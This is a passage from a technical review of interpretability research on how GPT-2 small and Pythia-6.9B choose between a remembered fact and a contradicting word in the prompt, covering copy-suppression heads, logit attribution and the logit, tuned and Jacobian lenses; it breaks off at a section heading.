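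Another explanation requires no change in recall. Similar words probably have similar vectors in the output matrix, so a head that raises the logit of "Google" will also raise that of "Apple" somewhat, keeping the gap between them small. If the average gap is smaller, ordinary variation between prompts will lead the model to give the recalled answer more often. Comparing the two logits in each of the ten groups would help distinguish these explanations, since stronger recall should also raise the true word's logit relative to unrelated words.

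### What attention and the MLPs contribute

To find what caused the gap, Ortu and colleagues calculated each block's contribution to Δ at the last position. In layers 0 to 4 of GPT-2 small, the attention blocks contribute almost nothing. From layer 5 to layer 10 they favour the counterfactual answer, peaking at about 1.4 in layer 9. The attention block in layer 11, the last layer, contributes about −0.8 and is the only block in the network that clearly favours the recalled answer.

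The MLPs contribute less. Their effect on Δ is clearly nonzero only in layers 9 and 10, where it reaches about 0.75 in favour of the counterfactual answer. Dotsinski and colleagues obtained nearly the same values, with peaks of about 1.3 for attention in layers 7 and 9 and about 0.7 for the MLPs.

Since MLPs can't copy from other positions, those in layers 9 and 10 were probably strengthening a word that attention had already brought to the last position. If so, the direct figures understate attention's importance. One could test this by removing the copying heads and checking whether the MLPs' contributions shrink.

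No MLP in GPT-2 small favours the recalled answer on average, which is surprising given how much earlier work tied recall to MLPs. This may be partly because contributions to Δ at the last position leave out the MLPs at the subject's last token, which Meng and colleagues found to be the most important. Another reason may be that Δ measures only the difference between the two answers. If an MLP added 1.0 to "Paris" and 1.75 to "Rome", its contribution to Δ would be +0.75, and it would appear to favour copying even though it also contributed substantially to recall. The small or positive values therefore show only that the MLPs added no more to "Paris" than to "Rome" on average, and the MLPs may still have contributed to recall.

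### The heads on each side

Splitting the attention blocks into their heads reveals that a few of GPT-2 small's 144 heads account for most of the effect.

| Heads | Answer they favour | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|
| L7H2 and L7H10 | Counterfactual | Together, 75% of layer 7's positive contribution |
| L9H6 and L9H9 | Counterfactual | Together, 65% of layer 9's contribution |
| L10H0 and L10H10 | Counterfactual | Among the strongest on this side |
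| L10H7 | Recalled | 33% of the network's total negative contribution |
| L11H10 | Recalled | 37% of the network's total negative contribution |

L10H7 and L11H10 supply about 70 percent of the heads' total contribution to the recalled answer's side of Δ. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already linked these two heads to suppressing copying in GPT-2 small.

Ortu and colleagues then looked at the attention weights from the last position. All the strongest heads, whichever answer they favour, attend heavily to the counterfactual position. This is expected for the copying heads, since "Rome" is at that position. For L10H7 and L11H10, it goes against the idea that a memory head fetches "Paris" from the subject.

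To find out how these two heads favour "Paris", Ortu and colleagues examined the two answers' logits separately. L10H7 writes −1.13 to the counterfactual answer's logit and L11H10 writes −1.05, by far the lowest values of any head in the network. Both heads write less than the average for their layers to the recalled answer's logit. They therefore favour "Paris" mainly by lowering the logit of "Rome". Ortu and colleagues suggest that the heads read from the counterfactual position because this lets them lower the counterfactual answer's logit without lowering the recalled answer's too much.

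A value of −1.13 would mean little if the head lowered every token's logit by the same amount. Ortu and colleagues used the TransformerLens software library, which by default shifts the output matrix so that logits average zero over the vocabulary. If they kept this setting, L10H7 lowered the logit of "Rome" much more than that of the average token, so the effect is specific to that word or to words like it.

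The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how the two heads differ. L10H7 lowers the counterfactual answer more than L11H10 does, yet it has a smaller share of the negative contribution to Δ, so its effect on the recalled answer must be less favorable. Suppose that L11H10 writes nothing to "Paris", the recalled answer. Its contribution to Δ is then −1.05, which is 37 percent of the total negative contribution, so that total is about −2.8. L10H7's 33 percent share is about −0.9. Because L10H7 lowers "Rome", the counterfactual answer, by 1.13, it must also lower "Paris" by about 0.2 under this assumption.

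### Copying first, lowering later

The contributions suggest that heads in layers 5 to 9, such as L7H2, L7H10, L9H6 and L9H9, copy the false word to the last position, and the MLP in layer 9 adds to its lead. L10H7 and L11H10 then reduce that lead in layers 10 and 11, but usually by too little to stop "Rome" from winning. For instance, the last attention block subtracts about 0.8, while the block in layer 9 alone adds about 1.4.

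The two phases overlap in layer 10. Attention in that layer still favours the counterfactual answer overall, although L10H7 contributes about −0.9 on the estimate above. The layer's other heads, including L10H0 and L10H10, must therefore add more than 0.9 in the other direction. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it, so L10H7 can respond only to what the layers up to 9 have written. L11H10 is one layer later, so it can also respond to the copying in layer 10.

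In the previous section's account, a memory head had to bring "Paris" to the last position for the model to recall it. In this account, "Paris" needs only a moderate score from somewhere, and it becomes the answer if the late heads push "Rome" below it. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the largest contribution to recalled answers comes from suppressing the false word at the counterfactual position rather than promoting the true one at the subject position.

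However, Δ doesn't show where that moderate score comes from. The logit of "Paris" at the last position also rises through the layers, but a component that adds 3 to both answers' logits contributes nothing to Δ, even if it raises "Paris" above the other 50,000 tokens. Lowering "Rome" produces "Paris" only if "Paris" has the next-highest logit. The traces explain fairly well why the two answers end up in a given order, but they explain less about how the true answer comes to outrank the other tokens.

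### Which steps are readouts

Most of this evidence comes from observing unmodified runs. The table lists the evidence for each step of the account and an intervention that could test it.

| Step | Evidence | Intervention that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" becomes available at the subject position | Logit lens at that position | Block attention from the last position to the subject and see whether the logit of "Paris" falls |
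| Heads in layers 7 to 10 copy "Rome" to the last position | Direct logit attribution and attention weights | Remove these heads and measure the final logit of "Rome" |
| MLPs in layers 9 and 10 strengthen the copy | Direct logit attribution | Remove the copying heads and see whether the MLPs' contributions shrink |
| L10H7 and L11H10 lower "Rome" | Direct logit attribution and attention weights | Remove the two heads or change their attention to "Rome" |
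| They do so because "Rome" has already been copied | The order of the layers | Remove the earlier copying heads and see whether the two late heads write less |

The order needs no experiment, since layer 9 always writes before layer 11, but it doesn't establish whether the late heads respond to the earlier copy. Those heads attend directly to the counterfactual position, so they could in principle lower the score of any word there, even if no earlier head had copied it.

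Ortu and colleagues did intervene on the two late heads. Removing both reduced GPT-2 small's share of recalled answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent, a net loss of about five in every six. Strengthening the heads' attention to the counterfactual position instead raised the share to about half. This is good evidence that L10H7 and L11H10 matter to the outcome, which direct logit attribution alone could not establish. The fall is only 3.5 percentage points, though, because the model gave so few recalled answers to begin with. The experiment also does not test whether the heads depend on the earlier copying.

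Research on other kinds of conflict also suggests caution about attribution. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts whose worked examples contain corrupted information. In Qwen3-4B, a more recent model, attribution identified heads especially susceptible to the corruption, mostly in the late layers. The researchers then removed heads to check their effect, because attribution does not guarantee causal influence. Their prompts do not conflict with a remembered fact, so the agreement about late layers is suggestive at most.

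Attribution can also mislead when later components cancel earlier ones. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak et al., 2024) describes a four-layer model in which certain heads consistently remove what earlier heads wrote, apparently to free space in the residual stream. Attribution then gives the earlier head a large positive value and the later head a large negative one, even though much of the earlier head's output never reaches the end of the model.

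In GPT-2 small, L9H6 and L9H9 account for 65 percent of layer 9's contribution, but that figure describes what they write, and we don't know how much of it survives layers 10 and 11. The negative values for L10H7 and L11H10 could reflect routine clearing of old information or a response to a word that is about to become the top prediction. Either process would lower the score for "Rome", and the sum over all components would be the same. To tell them apart, one would need to change what the earlier heads write and measure how the late heads' output changes.

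### The same traces in Pythia-6.9B

Pythia-6.9B copies less often than GPT-2 small, but it still does not give the recalled answer in about 70 percent of its prompts. As in GPT-2 small, attention blocks contribute more to Δ than MLPs do, and the strongest heads favoring each answer attend from the last position to the counterfactual word. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced these results and found that layers before about layer 17 had little effect on either answer's logit compared with later layers. The contributions to Δ are smaller than in GPT-2 small and are spread over more layers.

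In the last layers of Pythia-6.9B, the MLPs contribute towards the recalled answer, whereas in GPT-2 small they contribute towards the counterfactual one. Late attention to the false word and the MLPs therefore both help recall in the larger model. This fits Yu and colleagues' suggestion that much of the support for a recalled answer comes from MLPs. The difference between the two models also makes GPT-2 small a doubtful guide to how larger models choose between the answers.

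The order of events is also less clear in Pythia-6.9B. Ortu and colleagues identify L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 as the main heads favoring the recalled answer. Campregher and colleagues report that the strongest head is L15H17 for the counterfactual answer and L20H18 for the recalled one, which agrees with the model copying the counterfactual answer first and lowering it later. But L19H31 also promotes the counterfactual answer, two layers after L17H28 begins to lower it. These heads are all near the middle of the model's 32 layers, and copying and lowering seem to alternate across them, so "late" describes GPT-2 small better than Pythia-6.9B.

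Averages over all prompts also hide more variation in Pythia, the larger model, than in GPT-2. When Campregher and colleagues divided the prompts by the kind of answer they call for, the strongest GPT-2 heads varied in strength but not in which answer they favoured, the counterfactual or the recalled one. Several Pythia heads were less consistent. L19H31 has almost no effect when the answer is an organization, while L16H17, another copying head, has an effect only then. L24H5 favours the counterfactual answer for places and the recalled answer for languages. Its average contribution to Δ is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts. Ranking the heads by average contribution would therefore miss L24H5, although it can make a large difference to an individual answer.

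## The view that the fact-favouring heads suppress copying of any kind

In GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10 help "Paris" by lowering the score of "Rome", but the traces do not show why they lower it. The heads may use what the model learned about the tower to suppress a false word, or they may suppress "Rome" because it has already appeared in the prompt and the model is about to repeat it. On the copy-suppression view, the heads respond only to the repetition and neither recall nor check facts. They would then favour the recalled answer in the "Redefine" prompts because the word they suppress happens to be false.

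McDougall and colleagues came to this view from a different puzzle, which was why training would produce heads that systematically lower the score of the correct answer. Earlier researchers had found such heads in GPT-2 small on certain narrow tasks, so McDougall and colleagues looked at what one of them, L10H7, does on ordinary text.

### How copy suppression works

They describe the mechanism in three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

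1. Components in earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the prompt, here "love".
2. At the last position, the head detects this prediction in the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes against "love", lowering its logit, and the correct word "war" can win.

In the running example, heads in layers 5 to 9 raise the score of "Rome" at the final "in". L10H7 then attends to "Rome" in the first sentence and lowers that score. "Paris" gains only because it had the next-highest score, and the head never has to look up where the tower is.

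To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5 percent of predictions that L10H7 improved most, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the model. In 80 percent of the sample, the same word from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before L10H7 (as read by the logit lens), among the two words the head attended to most, and among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. In a sentence about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, for example, the model tended to predict "Adobe" again where the text has "passwords", and L10H7 made that prediction less likely.

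### The evidence in the weights

Examples from text could all share some hidden feature, so McDougall and colleagues also examined the head's weights, which are the same for every prompt. They first worked out what L10H7 would write if it attended to a single token whose vector held information about that token alone. For 84.70 percent of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the token was among the ten whose logits fell most, and for 98.86 percent it was in the lowest 5 percent. The pattern also held in real text from OpenWebText, where a word that L10H7 attended to strongly was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 percent of the time.

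McDougall and colleagues then tested which tokens the head attends to. A head sets its attention by comparing a *query*, a vector it computes at the current position, with a *key* it computes at each position it can attend to. For each token, they built a query from its output-matrix vector, as if the model were predicting only that token, and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72 percent of tokens, the best match was the token itself.

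GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its starting vectors and its output, so this result might arise simply because the head matches any token with itself. To check, the researchers built the query from the token's own early-layer vector instead of its output vector. The match became much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 responds to what the model is about to predict and not merely to the word at the current position.

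These calculations contain no subject or relation, so a head with these weights would lower "Paris" as readily as "Rome". They are simplified, however. In a real prompt, the vector at "Rome" also carries information from "The Eiffel Tower is in", which could in principle give the head some sign that the statement is false. The weights show that L10H7 can lower "Rome" without such a sign, but they don't rule out that it also uses one.

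### What the 76.9 percent measures

McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9 percent of L10H7's effect. To get this figure, they removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. At each position, they kept contributions from only the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of each contribution that lowered that token's own score. They replaced the other tokens' contributions with averages over many texts.

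The measure of how far the predictions moved is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The researchers averaged it over OpenWebText, once for the reduced head (D_reduced) and once for a run in which they replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with an average (D_removed). Then

effect explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_removed = 76.9%

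The number therefore measures L10H7's direct effect on the output, averaged over general web text. It does not measure how often the head suppresses copying, and it does not come from prompts with false statements. Leaving out the effects that pass through later components makes little difference, because most of L10H7's effect on the model's prediction error was direct.

The unexplained 23.1 percent also corresponds to a fairly large error, about half the size of the head's typical effect. This is because KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits when the change is small, so the percentage behaves like a share of variance, and √0.231 ≈ 0.48. Most of the loss comes from restricting what the head writes. That restriction alone kept 81.1 percent of the effect, while restricting only which tokens the head reads from kept 95.2 percent. The account does better on the 1 percent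 of predictions that removing L10H7 affected most, where it reaches 88.1 percent.

There is less evidence for L11H10. The paper's 76.9 percent figure covers only L10H7. In an accompanying blog post, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing apply the figure to both heads, but note that L11H10 suppresses copying to a lesser extent.

### Whether the heads respond to earlier copying

The order of the layers in the "Redefine" traces could not show whether the two late heads depend on the earlier copying. McDougall and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on this, using a task about names. The prompt describes John and Mary going to a store and stops just before naming the person Mary gave some milk to, so the correct answer is "John". Three heads, called name movers, copy "John" to the last position. L10H7 and L11H10 then lower the score for "John", but not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

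When the researchers removed the name movers, the later heads partly made up for the loss, which is called *self-repair*. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39 percent of it. They had less copying of "John" to suppress, so they suppressed the name less. Other heads supplied most of the rest by copying the name themselves. So the two heads respond to earlier copying, at least for names, and there is a fair case that they respond the same way to "Rome".

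L10H7 and L11H10 also interact. L11H10 tends to lower a word's score less when L10H7 has already lowered it, and removing L10H7 often makes L11H10 compensate. An experiment that changes only one of the two heads will therefore tend to understate that head's effect.

The names experiment counts against the idea that these heads favour the truth, because they push down the right answer. A test on repeated sequences of random tokens involves no facts at all. An induction head raises the token that followed last time, while L10H7 lowers it, more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 small. It also had the highest copy-suppression score on the names task.

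Researchers only partly understand how the heads detect copying. The simple account is that L10H7 detects the output-matrix direction for the predicted word. McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the signal passing from the name movers to the later heads and found that other information in the signal mattered too. They do not explain exactly when suppression starts or how strong it will be in a given text.

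It is also unclear why training produces such heads. One theory is that early heads copy too readily, because a word that has appeared once is usually more likely to appear again, and the late heads correct the excess. Another is that the late heads keep the model from becoming overconfident, which would fit the finding that L10H7 makes the model's predictions more spread out. A third is that they offset a tendency to repeat the current token, which could arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. That can't be the whole reason, since negative heads also appear in models with two separate matrices.

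Pythia is one such family, and McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression there too. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that stood out most in the attention test were among the three that worked most strongly against the correct name. No comparable analysis of the weights exists for the fact-favouring heads of Pythia-6.9B, so the case for copy suppression in that model depends on its behaviour.

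### Putting the true answer in the prompt

Campregher and colleagues devised the most direct test of whether the heads oppose false words or repeated ones. They replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one:

> Redefine: The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The Eiffel Tower is in

They then strengthened the fact-favouring heads' attention to the stated answer, as in the experiments with false statements. If the heads suppress only words that the model takes to be false, this should have little effect when the stated answer is true. If they suppress copying of any kind, the model should give the true answer less often.

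The share of correct answers fell steadily as α rose. GPT-2 small gave the true answer less than 90 percent of the time at α = 5 and less than 70 percent at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70 percent at α = 10, and when it missed the answer it mostly gave "the" or "also" instead. These words can still lead to a true statement, since the Eiffel Tower is also in the seventh arrondissement, but "Paris" was no longer the most likely next word. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

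A model at α = 10 is far outside normal operation and might fail for any number of reasons. The falling share at α = 5 and below helps to answer this objection, as does the arithmetic of the intervention. If the head normally raised "Paris" relative to other words, its direct effect at α = 5 would raise it five times as much. Later components and the final normalization complicate this, but they would have to reverse the head's effect to make the share fall.

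Campregher and colleagues also scaled randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small, using the prompts with false statements. The model mostly kept copying the false word up to α = 10. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, but the comparison somewhat favours their conclusion. A random head's attention to the word may be only 0.01, which α = 10 raises to 0.1, an ordinary value, while an attention of 0.6 becomes 6. A stricter control would use heads that attend to the word as strongly as L10H7 does.

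The researchers also replaced "Redefine" with other openings, including "Repeat", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". The main heads in GPT-2 small kept favouring the same answers, with limited changes in strength. If a head's effect depended on whether a statement was true, it might have changed when the opening called the statement true or pretend. But GPT-2 small may not understand such instructions well, so this is weaker evidence than the test with true answers.

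### The case for "copy regulators"

Wiegman and colleagues studied the same heads in GPT-2 but disagree with Campregher and colleagues over whether the heads treat true and false words alike. They describe the heads as "copy regulators", which penalize copying of the counterfactual answer and reward copying of factual information. Like McDougall and colleagues, they think the heads act on copying and do not retrieve facts. The two reproduction studies share a co-author, Maria Heuss, but Campregher and colleagues do not discuss Wiegman and colleagues' interpretation.

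Campregher and colleagues strengthened the heads on true statements and counted the model's answers. Wiegman and colleagues added a measure based on the softmax of the logits, and strengthened several fact-favouring heads at once. This raised factual accuracy by more than the heads' separate effects would suggest, and suppressing the copying heads as well raised it further. Strengthening a suppressor and weakening a copier both make the copied word less likely, so this result fits either interpretation.

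A head that lowers every copied word by the same amount can look selective if one only counts the model's answers. In an invented example, a prompt with the false statement gives "Rome" a logit of 16, "Paris" 14 and "the" 11. With the true statement, copying and recall both support "Paris", which has 18, while "the" still has 11. If the heads subtract 4 from whichever word the prompt stated, "Rome" drops to 12 in the first prompt and "Paris" drops to 14 in the second, so "Paris" wins in both. The heads seem to reject the false word and accept the true one, although they lowered both equally. Only a larger subtraction shows in the answers that the true word is suppressed too. If the heads subtract 8, the stated "Paris" drops to 10 and the model writes "the", much as Pythia-6.9B did.

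On a graph of probabilities, the softmax can also make a head appear to promote one word when it only suppresses another. Suppose the logit of "Rome" is 2 higher than that of "Paris", and all other words together are as likely as "Paris". Lowering the logit of "Rome" by 1.13, the average amount by which L10H7 reduces it, raises the probability of "Paris" from about 11 to 23 percent, even though the head adds nothing to the logit of "Paris".

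The prompts may matter as well. Many subjects in the GPT-2 set contain the true answer, so the model can copy it from the subject's name. Strengthening attention to the false word suppresses copying of that word but not of the true one. The model then produces the true word more often, and does so by copying it, which is close to what Wiegman and colleagues describe.

These explanations for why the conclusions differ are conjectures. One could test them by running matched prompts with true and false statements, leaving the heads at normal strength, and measuring how much L10H7 raises or lowers the stated word's logit relative to other words. A regulator should lower "Rome" and raise "Paris". A general copy suppressor should lower both, and perhaps "Paris" more, since the model predicts it more strongly when recall and copying agree. Until someone reports that measurement, general suppression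 is the better-supported account of L10H7, because the weights, the random sequences and the test with true answers all support it. "Copy regulator" may still fairly describe how the heads affect the model's answers on these prompts.

### Heads that depend on the kind of answer

The heads' contributions to Δ vary with the kind of answer, though one might expect heads that suppress any copied word to act equally on cities, languages and companies. Campregher and colleagues compared these contributions by sorting the prompts by the category of the subject and of the answer. They used GPT-4o to classify the sentence templates and checked the results by hand.

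In GPT-2 small, the category of the answer mattered far more than the category of the subject. The comparison used slices of 124 prompts that differed in only one of the two. One would expect this result if the heads act on the answer word, since heads that looked up the subject should have been more sensitive to its category.

The variation does not show that the GPT-2 heads hold knowledge about particular topics. A copy suppressor responds to how strongly earlier layers predict the copied word, so if the copying heads promote cities more than companies, L10H7 will also suppress cities more. Its contribution to Δ also shrinks whenever suppressing one answer lowers the other, which is likely for words as similar as the names of two languages.

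The heads in Pythia-6.9B have more distinct roles. The table also gives the words that Campregher and colleagues found by splitting each head's output weights into singular vectors, as Yu and colleagues had done for L15H7.

| Head | Answer it favours | Where it has most effect | Words linked to its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L16H17 | Counterfactual | Organizations | No clear topic, no geography |
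| L19H31 | Counterfactual | Places and languages | Some US geography, some materials |
| L20H18 | Recalled | Places and languages | Places and languages |
| L21H7 | Recalled | Organizations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| L24H5 | Counterfactual for places, recalled for languages | Places and languages | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |

The order of these heads fits copy suppression, which would produce a suppressor after each specialized copier. L16H17 copies organizations and L21H7 opposes them five layers later, while L19H31 copies places and languages and L20H18 opposes them in the next layer. However, nobody has tested whether removing L16H17 makes L21H7 write less, and L21H7's contribution is much smaller than L20H18's.

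The geographic words linked to L20H18 could mean that it recalls places, or just as well that it suppresses copied place names. A singular vector has no fixed sign, because flipping it along with its partner leaves the weights unchanged. The lists therefore identify the words a head acts on, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

The same doubt applies to L15H7, the "memory head" that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia-1.4B. If it suppresses copied capitals, reversing its output would turn it into a copying head, which would help explain why counterfactual answers rose so steeply after the reversal. It would help to know whether L15H7 attends to the country or to the false capital.

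L24H5 is harder to fit into either account, because whether it favours the true or the false answer depends on whether the prompt concerns places or languages. L18H10 also favours different answers in different categories, and its average contribution over all prompts is 0.00. One possible explanation for L24H5 is that a head tied to English-speaking countries simply makes words such as "English" more likely whenever the prompt concerns languages, without recalling or copying anything. If "English" is the true answer more often than the false one, the head will seem to favour recall in that category. Comparing its contributions on prompts where "English" is true with those where it is false would test this.

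All of these category differences come from direct logit attribution, since Campregher and colleagues did not scale the heads separately for each category. Dotsinski and colleagues provide some evidence from interventions, having found that modifying the heads as Ortu and colleagues proposed was ineffective in domains with few prompts in the original dataset. This is compatible with general copy suppression, since in those domains the true word may not have been the model's most likely answer after the copied word.

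## The view that early-layer readouts miss what the model already holds

The logit gap Δ between "Rome" and "Paris" hardly changes in the first five layers of GPT-2 small or in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a larger and newer model. The early layers may do nothing to decide between the two answers. Alternatively, the model may have already recalled "Paris" or copied "Rome" by then, in a form that the logit lens does not show. The flat part of the curve would then be a result of using the lens and tell us little about the model.

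### One direction out of 768

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as the model with its later updates set to zero. After layer l, the model's real output still depends on what the remaining layers add:

final logits = W_U norm(x_l + all later updates)

The lens drops the updates from later layers, so it treats each of those layers as the identity. It will show "Rome" only if the vector already stores "Rome" along the direction that the output matrix uses for that word. The architecture doesn't require this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and that only the last layers have to match the output matrix.

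The gap Δ is an even narrower measurement than the full readout. Writing w for a word's entry in the output matrix, the lens's gap at layer l is, apart from normalization,

Δ_l = (w_Rome − w_Paris) · x_l

The gap is a single dot product, which measures how far the vector points along one direction. In GPT-2 small, the vector can change in 767 other dimensions without affecting the gap. If "Rome" were clearly recorded only in those dimensions, the gap would still be zero.

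An invented example with two of the dimensions shows how this could happen. Suppose the output matrix reads the first coordinate as "Rome" minus "Paris" and ignores the second. After layer 3 the vector is (0, 2), so the lens reports a gap of 0. The later layers then add half of the second coordinate to the first, which makes the final vector (1, 2), and "Rome" wins by 1. The later layers used only information that was already in the vector at layer 3, but the lens missed it because the output matrix ignores the second coordinate.

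### Where the plain lens fails

Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens fails through much of the network in some models. On a sample text, it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token. Such a lens would tend to rank "in" first at the final "in" of the running prompt, and the gap between two words ranked far lower would mean little.

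The lens can also be biased towards some words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model about 75 times its size, differ by only 0.0068 bits. Such a bias could tilt Δ towards the same city regardless of the prompt.

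Early-layer readouts can miss information partly because the directions in which the vectors vary most change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, these directions differ more between layers that are further apart, and they often change sharply at the last layer. A few dimensions with very large values, which appear at layer 4 in that model, make the mismatch between layers worse.

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, so its failures in BLOOM do not justify dismissing the GPT-2 small traces, though they are a reason to check each model separately.

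### The tuned lens

To correct these problems, Belrose and colleagues trained a small translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l. Their *tuned lens* computes

logits at layer l = W_U norm(A_l x_l + b_l)

The matrix A_l converts the directions used at layer l into those the output matrix uses, and the vector b_l approximates what the later layers add on average. Training starts with A_l as the identity and b_l as zero, which makes the formula identical to the logit lens. Over 250 steps on ordinary text, training adjusts the translator to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's final ones, while the model itself stays fixed. In the invented example, the translator could learn to add half of the second coordinate to the first, and the lens's gap at layer 3 would then be 1.

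The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, right or wrong, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. Across the models tested, it had much less bias than the logit lens and gave the actual next word a higher probability.

The tuned lens could predict better without using the same information as the model, so Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions that most affected the lens and erased them from the model's vectors. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In a related test on Pythia 160M, they changed the vectors and compared how the lens's predictions and the model's output moved. The two agreed less in early layers, where the curves are flat, than in later ones, so the evidence is weakest for the early layers.

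One of their experiments resembles the conflict between recalled facts and the prompt. They gave models worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern in other models with the logit lens, but its readouts from these three were too poor to use. So, at least in these models, the earlier vectors supported the right answer better than the output did, and the logit lens could not show it.

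### Frequent words, rare words and the bias term

The tuned lens and the logit lens give nearly opposite results for the first layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models as they predicted the next word of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked token was one of the ten most frequent more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Roughly 80 percent of these early top predictions changed by the last layer. With the logit lens, tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the early layers.

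Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with a prediction based on word frequency and refine it as information from the context becomes available. They attribute the rare words in the logit lens's output to its failure to decode early vectors, since an almost random choice will usually be one of the tens of thousands of rare tokens.

They also checked whether the frequent words were an artifact of how the tuned lens is trained. KL divergence gives more weight to frequent tokens, so the translator might have learned to handle only those. They retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the weight of the token "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. Each token's average probability under the tuned lens also closely matched its average at the output. They argue that a training artifact should appear at every layer, because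 each layer's translator has the same objective, but frequent words dominate only in the early layers.

The retraining makes uneven weighting an unlikely cause. The other two checks are less decisive, because a lens that predicted the overall word frequencies for every prompt would also match the average output. A lens would be most likely to do this in early layers, if those layers contained little information that a linear map could use. The frequency predictions might therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

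Some evidence for this comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in roughly the first third of the model's layers. When they removed the vector b_l, the tuned and logit lenses gave nearly the same readouts. The tuned lens's early advantage therefore came from b_l, which is the same for every prompt. Gupta and colleagues studied other models, and removing b_l from their lenses would show whether the frequent words disappear.

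The constant adds (w_Rome − w_Paris) · b_l to the gap Δ, again ignoring normalization. If "Paris" is the more common word, the tuned lens may show it ahead at layer 1 in every prompt, even one about the Colosseum. Anyone tracing Δ with this lens should therefore test each pair of cities both ways, with "Paris" as the true answer in one prompt and the false answer in another. If "Paris" leads in both, the lead comes from the word itself rather than from recall.

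### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change in the vector at layer l affects the final vector, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit of change in one coordinate of the vector at layer l. In the invented example, increasing the second coordinate by 1 raises the first coordinate of the final vector by 0.5, so the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1).

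In a real model the Jacobian depends on the prompt, so the lens uses an average:

J_l = average of ∂x_final,t′ / ∂x_l,t

logits at layer l = W_U norm(J_l x_l)

The average runs over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t, so it includes a vector's effects on the next word and, through attention, on later words. If J_l is the identity, the formula becomes the logit lens.

To estimate J_l, Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. For each sequence, they ran the model once, then ran one backward pass for every coordinate of the final vector to compute how that coordinate depends on all the earlier vectors. They averaged the results over positions and then over sequences. This only has to be done once for each model, and a lens estimated from as few as ten sequences was better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps.

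For that comparison, they built six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known word that appeared neither in the prompt nor in its answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these words more reliably than the logit lens in all six sets, though the margin was modest in two. The tuned lens performed worst. The researchers also removed the direction that each lens assigned to the hidden word. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction had about twice the effect on the output in prompts that required two steps of reasoning.

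In Sonnet 4.5, the lens works well from about 38 to 92 percent through the network. After that, it mostly shows the word the model is about to produce. If the same proportions held in GPT-2 small, the useful range would begin around its fifth layer, after most of the flat stretch. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the range varies with model size.

Another difficulty is that the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes it as a measure of how a vector influences the model's outputs, and describes the logit and tuned lenses as estimates of the likely next token. In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens matched the model's next-word predictions worse than even the logit lens did through most of the network.

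This may explain a negative result posted on the forum LessWrong. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post compares ranks, such as 221 against 220. If these are the ranks of the next token, the result is what Gurnee and colleagues would predict, and it doesn't show whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps in GPT-2.

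For the running prompt, a gap computed with the Jacobian lens would measure whether the vector tends to make the model write "Rome" rather than "Paris", either as the next word or later. Only the next word matters at the final "in", so a variant that Gurnee and colleagues also tested, which counts only the effect on the same position, would suit the question better.

### What the repaired lenses still get wrong

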